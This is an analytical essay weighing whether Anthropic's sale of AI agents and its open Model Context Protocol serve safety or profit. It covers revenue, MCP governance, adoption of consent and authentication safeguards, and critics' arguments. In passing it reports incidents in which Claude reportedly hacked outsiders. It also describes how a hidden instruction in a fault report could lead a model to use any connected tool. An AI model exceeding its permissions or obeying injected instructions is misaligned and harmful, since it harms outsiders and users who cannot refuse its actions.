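Anthropic now has a very strong incentive to keep selling agents. Giving up Claude Code in February 2026 would have risked up to 18% of its revenue, and refusing to supply anyone's agents would have risked more. The incentive has probably grown since then because Anthropic has promised to spend so much on computing. At the end of September 2026, these commitments totaled about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than those payments alone.

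Anthropic could afford to lose a good deal of revenue for a while if it thought safety required it. At the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Giving up agents permanently would be much harder, because 70% of its $630 billion in major computing contracts can't be canceled, according to Tully.

When customers pay by usage, Anthropic generally earns more if an agent works for an hour than if it stops after five minutes and waits for a person. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to make agents that need less supervision. But Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with the previous model, so it doesn't necessarily try to make every task as expensive as possible. Lower costs could also increase revenue if they persuade customers to hand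 over more tasks.

These figures help show how much money Anthropic would have to give up if it decided that selling agents was a mistake. They don't establish why Anthropic sells agents, because someone who believes the funding argument would want the same money as someone who only wants to be rich.

The sales figures are even less informative about the original release. Cherny has said that Claude Code wasn't an immediate hit, which fits the tenfold growth in its use after general release. The $2.5 billion in sales came after the preview, so Anthropic can't have been responding to it when it released the preview. To find out how much revenue Anthropic was hoping for, we would need the forecasts its executives were using at the start of 2025.

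## What does Anthropic gain from an open protocol that rivals also use?

Anthropic charges for Claude Code, but it gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) away, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all use it. Critics who think Anthropic builds agents for the money can still explain why it would give competitors something so useful, because technology companies have been making money from free software and open standards for decades.

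### Why companies give standards away

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and founder of several software companies, set out the usual reasoning in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and gas. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A company therefore does best when its product's complements are as cheap as possible, which usually happens when many suppliers compete to sell the same thing.

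IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other manufacturers could make add-ons for it, and cheap add-ons helped sell the computers. Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 because it hoped to sell server software. Spolsky also counts setup time as part of a product's price, so the price can be high even when the product is given away.

Connectors are a complement to Claude. A company that wants an agent to handle its fault reports needs both a model and a way for the model to reach the reports. If a programmer takes a week to write the connection, the company pays for that week as well as for the model. MCP reduces that cost. Anthropic also bills many customers by the amount of text Claude processes, and tools mostly return text, so a useful connection tends to increase sales directly.

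The other commercial reason is network effects, which exist when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it or build things for it. Each new MCP server gives every compatible application something new to do, and each new application gives data owners another reason to set up a server. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analyzed such markets in 1985 and found that companies with small networks tend to favor compatibility with competitors' products, while companies with large networks tend to resist it, even when it would leave society better off.

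Shapiro and Hal Varian later gave a formula for this choice in their book *Information Rules* (1999). A company's reward from a technology equals the total value the technology adds to the industry multiplied by the company's share of that value. Suppose a connection system that worked only with Claude would be worth $100 million and Anthropic would keep 60% of that, while an open one would be worth $2 billion and Anthropic would keep 10%. Anthropic would get $60 million from the closed system and $200 million from the open one, so self-interest alone would be enough reason to choose the open one.

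### Who saves the work?

Connecting five AI applications to 100 tools takes 500 separate connectors without a shared protocol, whereas MCP needs only five clients and 100 servers, or 105 pieces of software. That is 395 fewer pieces to write, but how much each party benefits depends on who would have written the connectors.

| Arrangement | Written by application makers | Written by tool owners | Total |
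|---|---|---|---|
| Application makers write separate connectors | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Tool owners write separate connectors | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Shared protocol | 5 | 100 | 105 |

If the application makers would otherwise have written the connectors, each of them now writes one client instead of 100 connectors. The tool owners then have more work than before, but they accept it because one server gets them into five applications. If the tool owners would otherwise have written the connectors, each of them now writes one server instead of five connectors. Either way, the maker of a sixth application can now enter the market by writing one client, when the application would previously have needed 100 connectors.

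This last saving matters most to a challenger. In November 2024 ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, so a tool owner with time to write only one connector would sensibly have written it for ChatGPT. Suppose 80 of the 100 tool owners had chosen ChatGPT and 20 had chosen Claude. A shared protocol would give both applications all 100 tools, which is 25% more for ChatGPT and five times as many for Claude. It would also remove OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic in the number of tools available.

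OpenAI adopted MCP within about four months, although on this reasoning it should have resisted. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had a huge network of users but only a small network of tools. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* quotes Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who helps run MCP, as saying that all the platforms had tried their own plugins and extensions but "they just didn't get much traction". OpenAI therefore had little to protect, and joining could also save it work.

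### How widely MCP spread

By December 2025, a year after its launch, MCP had 10,000 active servers, and developers were downloading its software development kits (ready-made code for building clients and servers) more than 97 million times a month. The project's maintainers reported these figures and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the products that supported MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

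Downloads have kept growing since then. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Model Context Protocol (2026), published the same day, puts the monthly figure for the main kits at close to half a billion.

Download counts can overstate the number of users, however, because automated systems that build and test software often fetch a fresh copy of each component every time they run. One busy company can account for thousands of downloads. The count of servers is more reliable, because outsiders have looked for them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines that index devices on the internet to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and confirmed 7,973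 live servers. That count leaves out servers that run on a user's own computer or inside a company's private network.

### The donation and who governs MCP

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after Linux and many other shared software projects. Anthropic founded the new fund with OpenAI and Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Block contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg joined at the highest membership level. By October 2026 the fund had 305 members, including NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

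The foundation's governing board controls budgets and membership and approves new projects. Its chair works for Amazon's cloud business and its treasurer for Google, and Cooper of OpenAI also has a seat, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. But the board doesn't decide what goes into MCP, because each project controls its own technical direction. When MCP was donated, its maintainers told developers, "For MCP little changes".

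Volunteers and company engineers, arranged in tiers, make the technical decisions. Under the rules on Model Context Protocol's governance page, Core Maintainers steer the protocol and vote on proposals. Above them, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. One is David Soria Parra, an engineer who co-invented MCP. The other, since April 2026, is Den Delimarsky, who had moved to Anthropic from Microsoft, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced.

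The veto gives Anthropic less control than it seems to. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so Soria Parra would keep the veto if he left for Google. The Core Maintainers include Cooper and Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer. The Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects must approve any change to the governance rules. And because MCP has an open license, rivals who disliked a decision could copy the protocol and continue with their own version. They would lose some compatibility, but the threat gives the Lead Maintainers a good reason to keep rivals happy.

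Anthropic therefore gave up less control than the word "donation" suggests. It can no longer set MCP's terms alone, so it lost most of its ability to close the protocol or charge for it later, but it kept a great deal of influence over the protocol's contents.

### Did openness cost Anthropic anything?

A defender of Anthropic can point out that MCP makes it easier to leave Claude. A company that has set up MCP servers for its sales records and its code can connect them to ChatGPT or Gemini instead, without rebuilding anything. Connectors that worked only with Claude would have kept some customers from leaving.

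Anthropic may even have been making its own product easier to replace. Spolsky mocks Sun Microsystems for promoting Java, a language designed to let programs run on any manufacturer's computer, when Sun's business was selling computers. Similarly, if every tool works equally well with every model, customers can choose models on price. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 suggest that the danger is real, although MCP is at most one of many causes.

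But in November 2024 Anthropic was the smaller company and had more customers to win than to lose. Lower switching costs help whichever company is trying to attract its competitors' users. Anthropic also had no real chance of getting the industry to adopt a protocol that worked only with Claude. A closed MCP would probably have attracted few tool owners, so Anthropic didn't sacrifice much by making it open.

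The donation is slightly harder to explain this way, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot already supported MCP by then. A neutral home can't have persuaded them, but it could still have reassured everyone else. Amazon's Swami Sivasubramanian said in the foundation's announcement that this let developers "invest confidently", and GitHub said neutral governance made MCP a safer choice for large companies, which are Anthropic's main customers. Downloads quadrupled in the months after the donation, but they had already been rising quickly, so we can't tell from the growth what the donation contributed.

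Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation while it still had reasons to want openness, which makes it harder to abandon openness as it gets bigger. If Katz and Shapiro are right, a company should become less interested in compatibility as its own network grows, and Anthropic is no longer a small challenger. It has already restricted how outside agents can use Claude subscriptions. The donation counts in Anthropic's favor, but only modestly, because rivals and customers would have been less willing to depend on MCP without some such promise.

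Anthropic's explanation in December 2025 was mostly practical. Its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said in the foundation's announcement that MCP began as an internal project "to solve a problem our own teams were facing", and that the donation would keep it open and neutral. The launch text a year earlier was also about usefulness.

A company that wanted to spread safer practices would also have made MCP open, since rivals can't adopt a standard they aren't allowed to use. Openness fits both motives, so it's more useful to ask which practices Anthropic put into the protocol and whether other developers adopted them.

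### What the first version required

Anthropic wrote the first version of MCP using a convention common in internet standards. In Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. Anthropic required all messages to follow a fixed format and all software to support the same procedure for managing a connection. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), it also required servers to check their inputs, control access and limit how often tools run. It recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that an application ask for confirmation and show users what the application is about to send. It left out authentication (checking who is connecting) and authorization (deciding what they may do), but said it was considering ways to add both.

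The overview is a little confusing about consent. Anthropic wrote there that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case, so by the document's own convention it isn't a formal requirement. Anthropic added that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

When Claude asks the Jira server for a fault report, the server receives a short message with the name of the tool and the details of the request. The message is the same whether a person read it and clicked "allow" or the application sent it without asking anyone, so the server cannot tell the difference.

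The protocol's message format needs little enforcement. Developers had a selfish reason to adopt it, because if they get the messages wrong, the connection fails and they find out within minutes. But if they leave out the request for consent, everything still works and the agent is faster and less annoying to use, so in many cases they had a selfish reason to skip the confirmation prompts.

### Did the safety practices spread too?

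Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that connect to MCP servers. They discarded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), which left 1,723. They examined 50 by hand to develop categories, used an AI model to classify the rest, and checked a sample of its answers.

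Of the applications studied, 81.1% used one of MCP's official kits to communicate with servers, but only 37.2% asked for the user's approval before running a tool. The connection format had spread along with its official code, but most developers had left out the best-known safeguard that went with it.

Two of the applications, both valid uses of MCP, show how much freedom developers had. ChatMCP displays a box before each tool call and waits for the user to allow or cancel it. NextChat uses the official kit but passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs the call.

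Majeed and colleagues write that the standard doesn't specify any approval step. That is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which did recommend one, but nearly two-thirds of applications don't follow the recommendation, so it hasn't become customary.

Other kinds of oversight were more common. In 77.2% of the applications, users could switch particular servers or tools on and off in advance, and 90.8% kept some record of what happened. A fifth had neither an approval step nor a way to restrict tools. In those, a hidden instruction in a fault report could lead the model to use any connected tool, and the user would have no chance to refuse.

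The 37.2% figure has several limitations. All the applications were open-source, and commercial products may be more careful. About three in ten were developer tools or background infrastructure, where asking a person might make little sense. Frequent approval requests also aren't always safer, since users may stop reading them. Most importantly, nobody knows what the figure would have been without MCP. Anthropic's recommendation did a lot of good if only 10% of developers would otherwise have added an approval step, but none if 40% would have.

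The question has become more pressing as tools have become more powerful. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's analysis of about 177,000 MCP tools, in which tools that change something, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### The case of authentication

Authentication has a more encouraging history. In March 2025 the maintainers added rules for it based on OAuth, a system that lets someone give one program limited access to an account in another without handing over a password (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They have tightened the rules several times since, most recently in July 2026.

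Of the 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 30.45% used OAuth and another 29% required a fixed password-like key. The remaining 40.55% let anyone use their tools. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could have retrieved more than 5,000 records. The researchers also examined 119 of the OAuth servers closely and found at least one security flaw in each.

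That isn't a good record, but more than 2,400 servers now use OAuth, a security system that MCP lacked at launch. GitHub explains that most MCP servers had previously run on the user's own machine, which limited their use in large organizations, and that OAuth made it practical to offer them over the internet. This safer practice spread because it helped developers reach more customers, while asking for consent, which mostly slows an agent down, spread less well.

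Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because Delimarsky, who co-wrote the authorization rules, was then at Microsoft. According to the norm-setting argument, a careful company sets an example that its rivals follow. But in this case an engineer at a rival helped fill a gap that Anthropic had left, which was possible because the protocol was open. This is a good argument for Anthropic's decision to make MCP open, but it gives less support to the idea that safety norms depend on Anthropic.

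### Could Anthropic have asked for more?

Authorization is still optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version, still only recommends (SHOULD, not MUST) having a person who can refuse a tool call. But the maintainers have found other ways to allow for consent. A server can now respond to a request by asking for confirmation before it continues. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before its tools run a command that would delete data. An application could presumably still send back a "yes" without asking anyone, but its developer would have to build that deliberately.

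The maintainers are also preparing for agents that work unattended. In a draft file-transfer extension that Model Context Protocol described in November 2026, an application gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy decides. That is a reasonable way to handle an agent working overnight, but the quality of the safeguard then depends on whoever writes the policy.

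Anthropic could have been stricter from the beginning. It could have written the consent rule in capitals, or built an approval step into the official kits that developers would have to switch off. It could also have let companies advertise a product as MCP-compatible only if it passed a safety test. The Wi-Fi Alliance similarly lets manufacturers put its certification logo on a device only if the device passes tests that include security.

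Each of these would have made MCP harder to adopt. OpenAI and Google might have written their own protocol, and then Anthropic's rules would have applied to hardly anyone. A company that cares about safety could reasonably have started with an undemanding standard and hoped to tighten it later. A company that wanted as many tools as possible to work with Claude would have started there too, but with less reason to tighten the rules on consent once everybody was using it.

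## Who makes the accusation, and how do Anthropic and its defenders answer?

Anthropic's most prominent critics mostly ignore MCP and Claude Code. They accuse the company as a whole, usually over its race to build more powerful models, and leave readers to work out how much of the criticism applies to agents.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness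 as it Goes Public* (2026).

Nate Soares and Mikhail Samin, who each run an organization concerned with the dangers of AI, both signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and Verdon presumably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead, but they agree on the narrower point that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its reputation. That could be true whether or not the company was right to sell agents, and the text doesn't mention agents or any other product.

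Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That accusation is also about the whole company, and it concerns danger rather than motive. Anthropic could be the most dangerous company because its models are the best, even if its leaders have been sincere about safety.

Critics question Anthropic's motives in several ways, which need different replies. Some think the company's safety talk is insincere. Others think its people have deceived themselves, or that competition determines what the company does regardless of what they believe. Another objection is that Anthropic could have set norms without selling agents.

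### Is the safety talk only branding?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, comes closest to saying that Anthropic's norm-setting argument rationalizes its business in AI agents. She says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it is now dropping. Her main complaint, which concerns chatbots rather than agents, is that the company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm today's AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

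Khlaaf's complaint is better evidence that Anthropic has the wrong priorities than that it is insincere, because someone who sincerely believed AI might kill everyone would also spend less time on chatbot errors.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, attacks Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter defending such models. OpenAI and Google signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that hadn't signed. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions on them would hurt its competitors but not Anthropic.

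In October, a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, objected that the draft would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had advocated the ideas for months and had put them into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what a bill might look like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that Cimino addressed particular concerns at the margin and missed the central problem. Cimino's explanation of where the draft came from doesn't answer the question of whom it would benefit.

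Neither dispute has much to do with agents. And self-serving lobbying doesn't show that Anthropic is faking its fear of AI, since people with real fears also prefer rules that suit them.

Jacob Coxon, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, has supplied some of the best evidence against the charge of insincerity. He trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying that executives "express fear privately" while choosing more sensible-sounding words for the press. If the safety talk were branding, we would expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private.

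Two senior employees then backed Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

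People have accused Anthropic of advertising its product by hinting that it is frighteningly powerful. But Anthropic also said, ten weeks before a share sale, that nobody has a plan for controlling it, and few marketing departments would include that in an advertisement.

One of Soares's complaints also fits badly with the branding theory. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and says that Amodei changed the topic. Soares thinks Anthropic's communications are "slimy", but the fault here would be that Amodei played the danger down.

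Amodei answered the charge in an October 2026 reply to Calvin, listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every decision. That is true, but if a critic explains every sacrifice as marketing, nothing Anthropic does could count as evidence against that explanation.

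A list of expensive decisions is the right kind of answer to a charge of insincerity, but none of the nine decisions was about Claude Code or MCP. Hubinger's candor shows a fear of AI, which doesn't establish that Anthropic released a coding agent to improve norms. The replies are a good answer to the claim that the company's concern for safety is an act, but they leave open whether that concern had much to do with its decision to sell agents.

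### The reply that commercial success is the method

When critics point to Anthropic's revenue, the company usually answers that revenue is part of its plan. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and to make safety something AI companies compete on. Amodei had used nearly the same words two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he also wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

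This reply is better than it may sound, because the race to the top depends on a careful company making money. If Anthropic had built very careful agents and gone bankrupt, its competitors would have concluded that they couldn't afford to be careful. A critic who cites Claude Code's billions in revenue is therefore only citing something the theory requires.

But Anthropic's success may not persuade competitors to adopt its safeguards. Suppose that a safeguard costs a maker of agents 5% of its sales, and that Anthropic keeps it and still doubles its revenue. Competitors would then know that they could afford the safeguard, but also that they would sell more without it. They will probably study how Claude writes code before they study its permission prompts.

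Showing that a safeguard is affordable can still do some good. If a company claims that the safeguard would ruin it, lawmakers, large customers and the company's own engineers can point to Anthropic. But then they are the ones who change the company's behavior, and Anthropic's success only gives them a better argument.

The spokesperson also didn't say how much success is enough. A healthy company could make the demonstration, and Anthropic is much more successful than that. Amodei's October post answered that the race to the top works far better when the company running it is "at the frontier", a lesson he said he had "learned repeatedly". Staying at the frontier requires training extremely expensive models, so on this view Anthropic needs enormous revenue to have much influence at all.

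MCP is awkward evidence for Amodei. OpenAI and Google adopted it when Anthropic was much smaller than either. Anthropic's models were excellent, especially for programming, so one could say it was at the frontier in the sense that matters. But then influence would depend on good models and useful ideas, and revenue would be needed only to pay for them.

Calvin's criticism shows how much this reply has to justify. His complaints included Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, and its spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, and wrote that many of the things Calvin criticized were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change". He didn't deny that Anthropic was growing as fast as it could, but defended that growth as its strategy.

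Calvin also came closer to discussing agents than most critics do. He complained that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. He also objected to a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Both complaints are about AI that acts through tools, but neither is about the agents Anthropic sells or its reasons for selling them.

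### Have Anthropic's people persuaded themselves?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). He allows that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. His concern is power, whereas Soares asks whether it changes "the moral equation" if people earn billions while building something that threatens everyone. Soares says he has no confident answer about what is right in such dire circumstances, but he calls the promise to race more safely than the competition an "excuse". Both are writing about superintelligence, and neither mentions agents.

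We can easily extend the charge to agents. If the norm-setting argument is right, Anthropic's engineers are performing a public service by doing some of the best-paid and most interesting work in the world. Most people in their position would find that idea attractive.

People can deceive themselves without reasoning badly at any particular step, because they check unwelcome arguments more carefully than welcome ones. A weak premise can survive for years if everybody likes the conclusion. Hiring makes this worse. Suppose 100 researchers consider the case for working at Anthropic, 30 find it convincing, and only those 30 apply. Everyone hired will then accept an argument that the other 70 rejected. If an employee later changes their mind and resigns, the share of remaining employees who agree goes up. So we can't learn much about the argument from how many of Anthropic's employees accept it.

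Coxon seems to have had something like this in mind when he asked researchers, in his resignation posts, whether they should "put your head down because ‘it’s happening anyway’". That is the first premise of the norm-setting argument, and Coxon suggests it has become a way to avoid thinking about the rest. He was at Anthropic only briefly. According to paddo, he joined in July 2026 and worked on training models rather than on safety. But he also left before he had earned any of his shares, so he hadn't yet received the money that is supposed to cloud people's judgment.

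Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Harlan Stewart's response to an earlier essay by Amodei. Stewart says that AI companies define empirical evidence so narrowly that it "leaves no choice but to keep pushing ahead and see what happens". He regards this as a messaging strategy, though it would persuade the people who use it equally well. Stewart is discussing AI in general, but the early-learning argument for agents is similar, because nobody can learn what happens when the public uses an agent without letting the public use it.

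Hubinger's frankness about the danger is the most natural reply to the accusation. People who fool themselves about a dangerous job usually play down the danger, and Hubinger did the reverse, while adding, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". But if Anthropic's staff are rationalizing, their mistake is probably in moving from "this is terribly dangerous" to "so we should be the ones to build it". Believing in the danger doesn't protect them from that mistake and may even encourage it, since the more dangerous AI is, the more important it seems that careful people should be in charge.

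Amodei's personal history is a stronger reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, and that he had struggled with the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" before concluding that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. He also helped write a well-known 2016 paper on AI accidents, so the concern, at least, is older than the company. But he was describing his reasoning ten years later, in the month Anthropic went public. And believing that it matters how people build AI is a much weaker position than believing that Anthropic should sell agents so that others will build them well. He could have had sound reasons for the first belief and still adopted the second because it was convenient.

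A defender might also point out that the critics have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf, who signed the November statement, co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company. The point is fair, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because Anthropic's staff might have fooled themselves even if Wolf is as biased as anyone.

The charge is difficult to prove or to answer because someone who was self-deceived would also sincerely deny it. Its practical implication is fairly modest, which is that we should give little weight to how confident Anthropic's people sound.

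### Does competition decide, whatever anyone believes?

Coxon's main charge is that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly. This could be true even if nobody there is lying or self-deceived. Fortune (2026) reports his view that both Anthropic and OpenAI focus more on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under but, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake.

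People inside Anthropic accept much of this. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Amodei writes that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make AI's risks worse. Asked about Coxon in September, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

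Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". He notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about and has boasted of a $30 trillion potential market. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

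None of these people is writing about Claude Code, but their argument applies to agents more easily than a charge of insincerity does, because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking in February 2025. The market for coding agents was crowded, and competitors would have kept improving theirs whatever Anthropic's engineers thought about norms. This argument is close to the weaker version of the rationalization charge, which holds that money alone would have been enough.

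But if competition overrides everyone's values, then AI agents would have arrived with or without Anthropic, which is the first premise of the company's own argument. A critic who says the competitive pressure is irresistible can't comfortably also say that Anthropic could have relieved it by staying out.

Each company hurries because its competitors do, so one company's departure could relieve the pressure if it had only one rival, but would hardly matter if it had nine. Several companies were already selling coding tools before Claude Code, but some of the best of those tools ran on Claude. Anthropic could therefore have slowed the competition somewhat by refusing both to supply those companies and to sell a coding tool of its own.

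Anthropic's best reply is to accept the diagnosis and try to change the incentives for everybody. If companies can't resist competition individually, the obvious remedy is rules that bind all of them. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, though he stops short of the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon thought might be necessary. This reply doesn't address Karpf's objection that somebody other than the front-runner should write the rules, and it doesn't show that selling agents was a good idea in the meantime.

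Mowshowitz, who does not work at Anthropic, gives a more limited defense. He credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate. He writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Much of the dispute between Anthropic and its critics is about which half of that sentence matters. The norm-setting argument requires only that Anthropic be more careful than its competitors. Coxon and the signatories of the November statement want to know whether it is careful enough, and a company can fail that test even if it is far more careful than its competitors.

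### Could Anthropic have set norms without selling agents?

Prominent critics have done the least to develop the charge that bears most directly on agents. The charge is that Anthropic could have influenced how other companies build agents by doing research, publishing advice and supporting laws. If so, it didn't need to sell agents, and the norm-setting argument fails even if everyone at Anthropic believes it.

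There are some examples to build on. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Anthropic says it played a key part in the passage of SB 53, a California AI safety law. A law binds even companies that have no interest in following Anthropic's example.

Anthropic's own research may be the most informative case. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to a list of written principles. Amodei calls it one of the company's core innovations and says other AI companies have adopted aspects of it. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, months before it began selling Claude, so other developers could use the paper without a product to imitate. But some of them may have paid attention to the paper only because Claude later did so well.

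In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei replies that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". That is surely right, and it is a good reason for every company that builds agents to build them carefully, but it isn't yet a reason for another company to start building them.

Suppose five companies sell agents, and each has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. Anthropic could become a sixth seller with a 2% risk, or it could publish research and lobby for laws without selling anything. The table gives the chance of at least one accident in each case.

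| What Anthropic does | Risk from each rival | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 41.0% |
| Sells agents, and nobody copies its practices | 10% | 42.1% |
| Sells agents, and rivals improve | 9% | 38.8% |
| Only publishes and lobbies, and rivals improve as much | 9% | 37.6% |
| Only publishes and lobbies, and rivals improve half as much | 9.5% | 39.3% |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out two effects that could matter a great deal. Anthropic might lower the total risk by taking customers from more careless companies, or raise it by speeding everyone up. But the numbers illustrate the disagreement. A careful seller adds some risk of its own, which it has to offset by making its rivals safer. It also has to improve them more than it could have without selling anything. Showing that Anthropic's agents are safer than its rivals', or that its rivals have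 improved, doesn't settle whether it meets both conditions.

Anthropic can answer that a company without users would be guessing at many of the details, and that other developers can easily ignore published advice. Most of the developers in Majeed and colleagues' study ignored MCP's approval step, which counts against the idea that guidance alone would have been enough. But this also gives little support to the case for selling agents, since Anthropic was selling Claude Code for much of that time and the approval step still didn't catch on.

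Amodei doesn't think companies should rely on example alone, either. In the essay discussed in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls voluntary measures "a no-brainer" and says that government action "will also be required to some extent". Anthropic can reasonably say that its research, its support for laws and its sales of agents all help one another, but to answer the charge it has to show what the sales add to the other two.

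His claim about the frontier is an attempt to do that, and Cimino's defense of the leaked bill provides some evidence for it. Cimino explained that federal policymakers had wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as legislation. Congressional offices don't ask everyone for that. Anthropic's size and success may well have helped it get a hearing, as Amodei's theory predicts. The company used the opportunity to offer a bill that Calvin thought would make it harder for the government to stop Anthropic.

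## How could one tell a safety reason from a commercial one?

If a leaked email proved that Anthropic's leaders adopted the norm-setting argument only to help sell Claude Code, the argument itself would be neither stronger nor weaker.

### What a suspect motive proves

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. It would be a mistake to infer from this that her position is wrong. If the same position had cost her campaign donations, we might admire her courage, but it would be just as mistaken to infer that she was right.

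That applies to Anthropic's defenders too. If the company gave up a billion dollars for safety, this would be evidence that it was sincere, but not that selling agents makes the industry safer.

Klement points out that unreliable ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, aren't wrong every time. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to trace it to a method that is usually wrong. So if Anthropic's staff believe the norm-setting argument because they would like it to be true, their belief isn't evidence for or against it, and we still have to examine the premises.

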